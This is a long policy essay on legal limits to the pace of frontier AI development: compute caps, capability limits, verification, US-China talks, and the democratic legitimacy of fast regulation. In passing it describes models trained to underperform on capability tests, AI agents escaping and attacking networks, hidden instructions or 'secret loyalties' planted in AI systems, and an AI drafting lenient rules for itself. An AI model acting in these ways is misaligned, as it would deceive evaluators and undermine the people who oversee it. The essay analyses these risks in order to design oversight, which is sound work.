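A law can limit the pace of AI development by capping inputs to research, such as computing power, or the capabilities of the resulting models. Computing power is easier to measure, but developers can still make progress under a cap by using the same amount more efficiently. A capability limit addresses lawmakers' concerns more directly, although a developer may not discover that a model exceeds it until after training.

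| What the law limits | Example | What officials check | How a firm could comply in form only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of computing power used for research | SB 27 | Records of what the chips did | Relabel research as safety work or customer service |
| Use of new models in AI research | SB 27's waiting period | The date a model last changed, and logs of its use | Leave the model alone and improve the software around it |
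| Growth in capability | SAFE AI Act draft | Test scores, including for unreleased models | Train the model to score badly |
| Estimated risk | A proposal from the AI Futures Project | Outside assessors' estimates | Press assessors to be optimistic |

The waiting period has a useful property, which is that it becomes stricter as AI research speeds up. If a developer produces a new model every six months, a 60-day wait means that its researchers spend two of those months using the previous one. If it produces a new model every two weeks, the same wait keeps them about four models behind. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should therefore find this limit fairly cheap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. (The project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher.)

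A limit on capability growth would need a measure that works for the newest models. METR's time horizon, which such a rule might use, is already unreliable for the longest tasks. The AI Futures Project proposes a broader index with some private tests, and says evaluators could detect deliberate underperformance by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks. That might work, but the regulator still wouldn't know how much a ten-point rise in the index mattered.

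The project's preferred system would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might set a maximum of about 1% a month. A company with a safer method could then move faster. But the estimates would depend heavily on judgment, and a government could use them more easily than a compute cap to punish a company it disliked.

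### A cap of 30 per cent

Suppose California sets the research cap at 30%. A developer has 500,000 identical chips and uses 300,000 of them, or 60%, to build stronger models. To comply, it has to move 150,000 chips to other work, such as serving customers or safety research.

The 30% cap halves the developer's research computing at once, but it doesn't limit how fast that computing grows afterwards. If the company doubles its total number of chips in a year, the cap would allow 300,000 chips for research, as many as it used before the law. To keep research at 150,000 chips, officials would have to lower the cap to about 25% after three months and 15% after a year. Focal News reports that the state would adjust the caps quarterly, so this is possible, but each cut could bring more lobbying and perhaps a lawsuit. Better algorithms would also let the developer do more with the chips it still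 had.

The developer might also move chips on paper only. It could do the following:

1. Label 40,000 chips as safety research, although the results mostly improve its next model.
2. Sell the use of 60,000 chips to a start-up that does AI research with the developer's models and passes back what it learns. The developer reports this as customer service.
3. Use 50,000 chips for research with models trained on fewer than 10^25 operations, which the bill exempts.

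The company would then report 30% while still using 60% for research. Lifland and colleagues, who support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, raise the second and third problems. They consider the exemption for smaller models the bill's most serious flaw and recommend removing or revising it.

A developer could also understate its research share in the monthly report, because SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second when they use less precise numbers. If the developer in the example served customers with the less precise numbers and did research with the more precise ones, it could count the 40% of its chips outside research twice. Its reported research share would fall from 60% to about 43% (60 divided by 140), even though every chip was doing the same work as before. Counting hours of use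 on each type of chip would make this harder.

### Finding and punishing a breach

An auditor who saw only the monthly report would probably miss all of this, but one with an employee's access could compare the report with the code that ran on the chips, question researchers, and trace the start-up's results back to the developer. The AI Futures Project also suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, so that they can't disguise research as ordinary sales.

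Safety research is the hardest category to police because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The project would require companies to publish most of the code and results from work they count as safety research when allocating computing power. A company that used this allowance to improve its products would pay the full cost while sharing the benefits with competitors. But if the rule exposed too much, researchers might avoid using the company's best models and methods, which would make the safety research less relevant. The project therefore suggests starting with about 5% of computing power and raising the share to perhaps 25% if the system works.

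Under SB 27, independent verification of the reports wouldn't start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap took effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. Outside evaluators at Anthropic already have something like an employee's access, but Anthropic grants it voluntarily. A reader responding to the AI Futures Project pointed out that a company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then restrict access once an audit threatened its training. The law would need to make access compulsory before the cap took effect.

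The attorney general could respond to a breach by seeking a court order and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The bill leaves this percentage blank too. If it were set very low, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could pay $1 million every day for a year, which is only about 0.7% of its revenue. A fine also can't undo what the developer learned. Legislators could require companies to offset any excess research the following month. Under a 30% cap, a company that used 40% for research one month would have to stay at 20% the next.

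The April 2027 start is ambitious. New California statutes normally take effect the following January, and an earlier start requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The federal government could hardly move faster without a new law from Congress. No existing statute mentions shares of computing power or limits on capability, and the Defense Production Act is no better suited to a slowdown than to a ban on releases, although the AI Futures Project says the federal government could already require companies to slow down.

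### What one country can achieve alone

The most serious objection to a national limit is that it would give up the country's lead in AI. An American law would bind companies that American courts can reach and voters can influence, while Chinese developers carried on. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military or economic advantage, a democracy that slowed down alone might let an authoritarian government decide how everyone uses it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports legal speed limits but rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

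If one country slows its AI development and a rival doesn't, the most it can delay its own progress before the rival catches up is the length of its lead. Suppose the United States leads China by *L* months and slows to a fraction *r* of its usual speed, while China continues at full speed. China catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. With a six-month lead and half speed, that takes 12 months, in which the United States makes six months' worth of progress, a delay of six months. Slowing by a different amount would change when China catches up, but the delay by then would still be six months.

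The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need around a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms, for example by training their own models on American models' answers, a method called distillation. Slower American progress and better security would both give them less to copy, so a country that slowed down while protecting its models from theft could even increase its lead. Nobody has tested this, and the one-year estimate is a judgment by people who favour a slowdown.

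Supporters of pacing disagree about whether a year would be enough. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting models to reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore require an agreement with China. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it was serious and, if China refused a deal, resume as slowly as it could without losing.

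Other democracies could help extend a delay in AI development somewhat. The Institute for Progress wants the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chips and the machines that make them, which would lengthen their lead and so allow a longer delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that democracies also share safety research and standards for reporting incidents. A country with no frontier developer can't slow AI much by limiting its own companies. But the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands has more influence over the pace of AI than the size of its AI industry would suggest.

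### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but they have not announced any limit on its development. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel and describes it as a hotline. It could help if an AI agent escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, whose government might wonder whether the attack was deliberate.

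Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

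The written record contains arrangements for talks and a broad Chinese statement of principle. Neither government has to report its computing power, admit inspectors or slow AI development. The military promise resembles one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments can accept such a promise without changing how their companies develop AI.

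### Checking another country's data centres

To enforce a treaty on the pace of AI development, governments would need to find the chips and then establish what they were being used for. Finding them is easier. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and data centres that large show up in satellite images and electricity records. But a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from above as one answering customers' questions.

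Inspectors could attach devices to the network between chips to monitor how much data the chips exchange. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while serving customers requires much less communication. The AI Futures Project suggests changing the hardware in some data centres so that they can only serve customers. These measures might catch a large training run, but serving customers and running automated research can look very similar, because in both cases the chips are running a finished model. Each government would also worry about smaller, undeclared data centres and about inspectors stealing secrets.

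*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores how oversight of computing power could support both national rules and international bodies modelled on nuclear ones. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure uranium when checking that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. AI inspectors would have a harder job, because an operator can change what a chip is used for in seconds by running a different program. The Institute for Progress recommends that CAISI and industry build a fully verifiable data centre to test inspection methods. Building it now would be useful even without a treaty, since a national cap needs some of the same tools.

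### The cost of waiting

Some critics object that even an effective limit would delay AI's benefits. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If better AI would eventually save 10 million lives a year, a one-year delay would lead to 10 million more deaths, roughly 0.12% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.12 percentage points, or about one in 800. Someone who thinks that the risk is close to zero, or that an extra year of research wouldn't reduce it, should oppose the limit.

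The design of the limit also affects how much it delays AI's benefits. A cap on research would leave more chips for customers, who could use existing models to develop drugs or find security flaws. A ban on new data centres would delay these uses as well. The Institute for Progress prefers a conditional approach. The government would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research that would pose severe risks, and act only if companies crossed them. It would then encourage those companies to move computing power and staff to safety research or useful applications. Under this approach, AI could still progress much faster than it does today.

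### Resilience instead of a speed limit

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put institutional reform first in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will shape AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

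Building resilience is a strong alternative to a pace limit because it doesn't depend on knowing how capable the next model will be. A hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is safer whether the attack comes from an American model, a Chinese one or a person. Its managers can prepare without a treaty or access to a developer's computers. If a pace limit failed because companies evaded it or China ignored it, the hospital would still have its backup systems. The money and political effort that go into a limit with an uncertain effect could instead go into thousands of such improvements.

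But these improvements take time, and pace limits are meant to provide it. Altman's stated reason for slowing down was to let society "harden" against new capabilities. Some harms may also move faster than any defence. The Institute for Progress gives the example of an engineered virus that spreads before anyone can develop countermeasures. And preparing hospitals doesn't prevent a developer from losing control of a system that is designing its own successor. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is weakest in that case, so it depends heavily on their doubt that automated research will produce superintelligence.

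Governments could begin with measures that are useful under either view, such as monthly compute reports, compulsory access for auditors, and funding for cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases. A legislature could also pass a limit on the pace of development that takes effect only when automated research crosses a stated threshold. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, companies might never reach it. But the threshold would be useless if only the companies could tell when they had crossed it, and the monitoring bill now before Congress would let them withhold the figures needed to tell.

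## How can fast regulation stay democratic?

A power to stop an AI model within a day is both useful and dangerous because the official who holds it doesn't have to ask anyone first. Elections come every few years, lawsuits take months, and Congress may be in recess when an order goes out, so a mistaken or dishonest order may do most of its damage before anyone can overturn it.

### Three tests of legitimacy

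A decision can be democratic in one respect and not in another. It is authorised if elected representatives granted the power and its terms cover how officials are using it. It has public reasons if officials explain it in a way that outsiders can check. It is contestable if the people it affects can get it reversed by someone those officials don't control.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was arguably authorised, because it rested on an export-control statute. But the department published no reasons for it, and Anthropic could barely contest it without ordinary court review. The department later dropped the controls, but nobody could have forced it to.

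An institution can be weak on one test and still be acceptable if it is strong on the others. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the example of central banks. Their reasoning may be hard to follow, but they have to testify to legislators, who can see whether inflation is on target, and politicians can replace their leaders. Good results alone are a weaker justification. Verfassungsblog accepts that giving the European Commission wide powers to update AI rules reduces democratic legitimacy somewhat, and suggests that more timely rules could restore some of it. But this works only while people agree that the results are good, and they may well disagree in the case of AI.

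Elections are a blunt check on fast regulation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as the way people keep a government's goals in line with their own. But voters judge a government on everything it has done over several years, so they are unlikely to remove it over one order to one company.

### Power in a few hands

Advanced AI could also weaken checks on power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or one person, could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Today even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. If AI systems did their work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation. The paper's summary names the heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

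The argument assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that other people with similar systems don't stop the attempt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes some routes that don't require a dramatic coup. For example, an insider could plant hidden instructions in the systems that control an automated military, or a company could turn a temporary technical lead into lasting economic dominance.

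Regulation can shift this power without reducing it. Weak regulation leaves it with a few companies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. Strong regulation could give more of the power to the president, whose administration might keep a model from the public on safety grounds while its own agencies went on using it. A halting law should therefore bar the government from using any model it has ordered off the market, except to test it.

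*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and institutional limits. Davidson and colleagues propose more specific limits, namely audits for "secret loyalties" (hidden tendencies to serve a particular person) and rules for how governments may use advanced AI. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would prevent one company's chief executive, or a spy in that company, from controlling all of a country's defences. It would also give thieves more models to steal, so every supplier would need good security.

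### Does regulation give the state too much?

Some opponents of AI regulation think it would do more harm than it prevents. A government that decides who may build and use the most capable AI could reward its friends and punish its critics. To enforce its decisions, it might also have to watch what people do with their computers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to ban the development of superintelligence. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban would add little to state power. States already ban other dangerous technologies, including chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian, and this ban would apply to governments too. The page also argues that enforcement wouldn't need to be very intrusive, because frontier AI currently requires huge numbers of specialised chips.

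The chemical weapons ban supports this answer, even though officials stretched it. US federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, under the law that implements the ban. She had spread irritant chemicals on the door and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law didn't cover such a case. The court could correct this abuse of a reasonable ban because the ban had a fairly clear purpose and Bond could appeal.

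The answer works less well for milder kinds of regulation. A ban that applies to everyone leaves officials few choices, whereas a licensing system or an adjustable cap on research lets them treat companies differently. The most sweeping proposal may therefore require less trust in officials than a moderate one. The answer also depends on AI development still needing large numbers of chips. The website acknowledges that meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop within ten years, unless governments restrict chip improvements and research into algorithms. Restricting research would affect what scientists may publish, which is much more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

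### Limits on emergency powers

The oldest safeguard is a time limit. In an emergency, the Roman Republic could give a dictator full authority for up to six months. Rost cites Cincinnatus, who in 458 BC dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. But the limit depended on powerful men choosing to respect it. Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

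A time limit also does little if the official who benefits from the power can renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have extended the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Kentucky changed its law in 2021 so that many of the governor's emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the legislature extends them.

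The FRONTIER Act's halting orders, which the Secretary of Commerce can renew every 90 days, are closer to the federal model. Congress could let the secretary renew an order once and require a congressional vote for each later renewal. Congress would then have to vote on time, even during a budget fight, or the order might lapse and a dangerous model might come back.

Strict limits on one power can also lead officials to use another. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers instead imposed lockdowns under public health law, which gave Parliament less control. An American administration could likewise turn to export controls, so the limits need to cover every power officials could use to stop a model.

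### What a secret court can catch

Much of the evidence for halting a model could be secret, such as the results of a classified test of whether it can help build a biological weapon. The United States has had judges review secret evidence since 1978, when Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the surveillance of suspected spies. The judges meet in private and normally hear only the government's side.

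From 1979 to 2012, the court rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 applications. The judges were less compliant than that suggests, because they often demanded changes first. In three months of 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially after the court questioned them. But the court had secretly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2006, and the public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Two years later an appeals court, which heard both sides, ruled that the statute didn't allow the bulk collection. Congress then ended the programme, let the secret court appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy and civil liberties, and required the government to release that court's important rulings, at least in summary.

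The court still approved flawed applications. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The four judges who approved those applications saw only what the Federal Bureau of Investigation gave them, while the inspector general could read the bureau's own files.

Court review should work better for an AI halt than for surveillance. A surveillance target doesn't know about the case, but a developer knows its model is offline, has a strong reason to fight the order, and understands the model better than the government does. If the evidence were classified, the court could show it to lawyers and an independent expert with security clearances. Britain has used such lawyers, called special advocates, in national security cases since the late 1990s, but they generally can't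 discuss the secret evidence with their client. That would be a serious handicap in an AI case, because the developer's engineers may be the only people who can spot a flaw in the government's test.

Inspectors general can find what judges miss because they work inside a department, have access to its records and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. But they are easy to remove. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them.

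A duty to publish is harder to remove quietly. Even when the evidence has to stay secret, a statute could require the Commerce Department to publish within a week the name of the model, the legal power the department used, the general type of danger and the date the order ends. Courts and congressional committees would get the rest. The same duty could apply to the criteria for reviewing new models, which the White House has kept unpublished.

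Governments can also divide control, so that one body finds the danger, another issues the order and a third decides whether to extend it. Involving several bodies takes time, so it suits extending an order better than issuing the first one. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests dividing technical capability as well, through oversight bodies with subpoena power and publicly owned AI infrastructure. A court or legislature with its own AI systems wouldn't need to rely on the administration or the developer to interpret test results.

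### Asking the public

None of these institutions can say how much risk the public is willing to accept. Polls give some idea, although Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they only broadly indicate how people would judge different proposals. Companies and governments have therefore tried asking people in more depth.

Collective Constitutional AI is probably the best documented of these experiments. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written set of principles, called a constitution, and in 2023 it worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to write one with the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without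 that filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, and moderators cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements.

The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups. Rather than ranking statements by overall popularity, they multiplied the estimated shares of each group that agreed with a statement. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 40% of the other would score 0.38, while one supported by 90% and 80% would score 0.72, just below the final cutoff of about 0.723. The researchers set the cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

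*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a step towards more democratic AI but criticizes it as a kind of majority rule. The criticism is only partly fair, since either group could block a statement. But the method protects only the groups the software finds, so a religious minority spread across both groups would have had no protection.

A test model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well at language and mathematics. But Anthropic had no obligation to use the result. The political theorist Hélène Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, with help from outside experts and the model itself, but not the public. The document lists "several Claude models" among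 its authors (Kolt 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*), so the models had a larger formal role in writing it than the people who use them.

OpenAI's version had somewhat more effect. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI changed the document in some places where participants disagreed with it, and rejected or postponed other changes after an internal review. It didn't show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledged that such an automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

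Taiwan's 2024 assembly on scam advertisements is the clearest case of public input leading to binding law. Scammers were using AI to fake endorsements by famous people. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 volunteers who statistically matched the population. SayIt's *Interview with Indo-Pacific journalists* (2025) gives the figures as 100,000 texts and 450 people. Participants deliberated at tables of ten, and a proposal could advance only if its supporter convinced the other nine. They wanted platforms to label every advertisement as a probable scam unless the person endorsing it had signed it digitally, and to pay for losses from unsigned ones. In an interview on archive.tw (2025), Tang says the legislature passed a law on digital signatures that May and one on fraud in July, and that such advertisements have since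 almost disappeared.

This is the minister's own account. The assembly also had some advantages that one on frontier AI would lack. Almost everyone opposes scams, and the government convened the assembly because it wanted to act. People would disagree much more about whether to delay a model that might cure diseases but might also help terrorists.

California's programme is larger but less representative. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes it as deliberative democracy, different from a poll or a town hall. Any resident could take part, so participants were probably more interested in AI than other residents. Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) says an open questionnaire on AI and work ran from 7 May to 2 July, followed by small group discussions. Participants most strongly supported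 making companies accountable for harm, limiting the effects of AI's resource use, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says the recommendations will "help guide" policy, so they are not binding.

Even a president's promise may not protect a citizens' assembly's proposals. Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. A statute could at least require the regulator to answer each recommendation within a fixed time and publish its reasons for rejecting any. This would stop officials from silently ignoring recommendations, without letting a few hundred unelected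 people make law.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at setting values and reviewing whether officials acted legitimately, but poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents. They are too slow to choose an emergency response, though they could help set its limits in advance. For example, an assembly might let officials cut off everyone's access to a model for two weeks, but never let them choose which news organisations keep it.

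*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, a global assembly that would help set the pace of AI development. It argues that evaluators engaged by the companies can't reassure a rival government, but that an assembly independent of both companies and governments might. This seems optimistic, because randomly chosen citizens can't inspect a data centre, and those from China might not feel free to disagree with their government.

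### May AI help make law?

Governments are starting to use AI to draft laws. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, notes that a municipal government in Brazil did so in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally, and that the US Department of Transportation reportedly has a similar plan for regulations. The Brazilian law, in Porto Alegre, concerned water meters. The councillor who proposed it waited until it had passed to reveal that ChatGPT had written it. His colleagues had still read it and voted for it, so the law was authorised in the usual way.

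Using AI to draft bills would save less time than one might expect, because drafting isn't what delays most AI bills. AI could help more with rulemaking, where agency staff may have to read and answer thousands of public comments. The Carnegie Endowment sees value in using AI to make large amounts of public input understandable to policymakers. But AI can also produce fake comments. Even before chatbots were common, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal proposal about internet service were fake. A California bill, SB 1159, would specify that AI systems don't count as a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's open-meeting and public-records laws.

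Kolt's larger concern is that AI systems could undermine the rule of law if they write and enforce rules with little human involvement. They could change rules so fast that nobody knew the current law, write opinions that people couldn't understand, or demand precautions that no human could take. Kolt argues that rules that adapted to each situation in real time would be arbitrary power rather than law, because they would be neither general nor public.

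Ordinary procedure would prevent much of this. If a legislature has to vote on every statute and an agency has to publish every rule 60 days before it applies, a machine's writing speed matters less. Two of Kolt's other worries are harder to answer. Many legal tools may run on the same few models, so one model's bias could affect the drafting of a statute, the agency's reading of it and a judge's opinion. And an AI system that helps write the rules for AI could make them more lenient for itself. A regulator of AI should therefore at least disclose which models it used to draft a rule, and avoid using a developer's own model to write rules for that developer.

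Using AI to enforce laws could be worse than using it to draft them. People break minor laws constantly, and governments lack the staff to punish every violation. Kolt warns that AI could make "perfect enforcement" possible, which would leave little room for civil disobedience. It could even punish people before they had a chance to challenge a law in court. The companies or governments that controlled the enforcing systems would also gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

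### Representatives that act at machine speed

Some researchers think human procedures will be too slow. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, imagine a powerful company whose AI obtains permits for an infrastructure project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically. They propose giving the public AI representatives that could negotiate limits on such a project in real time. These representatives would use a structured model of what people value and record justifications that others could audit.

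One way to build such a model is Moral Graph Elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer, which tends to lead them away from slogans. Participants then judge which of two values would be wiser to follow in that situation, and software combines their judgments into a graph of values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

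That figure is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the participants were judging how a chatbot should talk, not whether to move their town. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that representatives that extrapolate from people's past preferences lack accountability. They hope richer models of values and auditable reasons would help, but describe the approach as mostly theoretical. A voter who disliked the bargain couldn't easily tell whether the representative had misunderstood the public or the public really disagreed with the voter.

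In the permit example, a simpler solution is also available: the permit office can refuse to decide in less than 60 days, however quickly the company's AI fills in the forms. Edelman and colleagues would reply that countries which insist on human speed may lose out to those that don't. That risk matters in trade or defence, but it is a weak reason to let an AI agree to the demolition of people's homes.

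Some decisions can't wait, such as the response to an AI agent that is spreading through a network. Stock exchanges offer a model. American exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, as happened four times in March 2020. The machines act within seconds, but people wrote the rule in advance, regulators approved it, and any trader can read it. An AI law could let a computer briefly cut off an escaped agent's access, while leaving every longer restriction to an official.

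### An authority nobody can follow

A government might eventually have access to AI that makes better decisions than any official. Rost argues that existing ideas about legitimate authority would then stop working, because they assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Citizens have to be able to follow the reasons for a decision, recognise when it is arbitrary, and judge whether the authority has done well.

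Rost distinguishes two problems that people often confuse, opacity and incomprehensibility. A system is opaque if people can't see its reasoning, perhaps because nobody has the right tools or because a company keeps it secret. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's highest court let judges use a secret commercial formula that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but only with warnings about its limits. Better tools or a disclosure law could fix opacity. A system is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow its reasoning even with full access to it, so a disclosure law wouldn't help.

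Democracies can tolerate central banks that are hard to understand because other checks on them still work. With a superintelligent authority, Rost expects the checks to fail together. Legislators couldn't evaluate its testimony or tell whether its results justified replacing it. Judging it by its record alone, as a patient judges a surgeon, would be unreliable because the system could influence the statistics they used, and nobody would know what would have happened without it.

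The argument has limits. Rost considers a single system with binding authority, and acknowledges that several systems checking one another might do better. People can also often check answers they couldn't have found themselves. If an AI system discovers a flaw in a power grid's software, engineers can confirm it by testing the software. But testing can't settle whether a country should accept a 1% risk of disaster for faster medical progress, and superior intelligence doesn't give anyone the right to decide that for everybody else.

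Opaque AI systems already cause problems, even though they are far less capable than a superintelligence would be. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often don't know that AI has affected them, or why it produced a particular result, which makes it harder for them to get a remedy when AI harms them.

Governments could let officials use AI to find evidence and options, but require them to defend each decision with reasons that a court and the public can assess without trusting the AI. Requiring only a human signature wouldn't be enough, because an official who can't assess the AI's advice will usually sign. The stricter rule would sometimes mean giving up a better decision because nobody could explain it. These losses would grow as AI improved, and a government in a crisis, or in competition with a less scrupulous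 one, would be under growing pressure to drop the rule.
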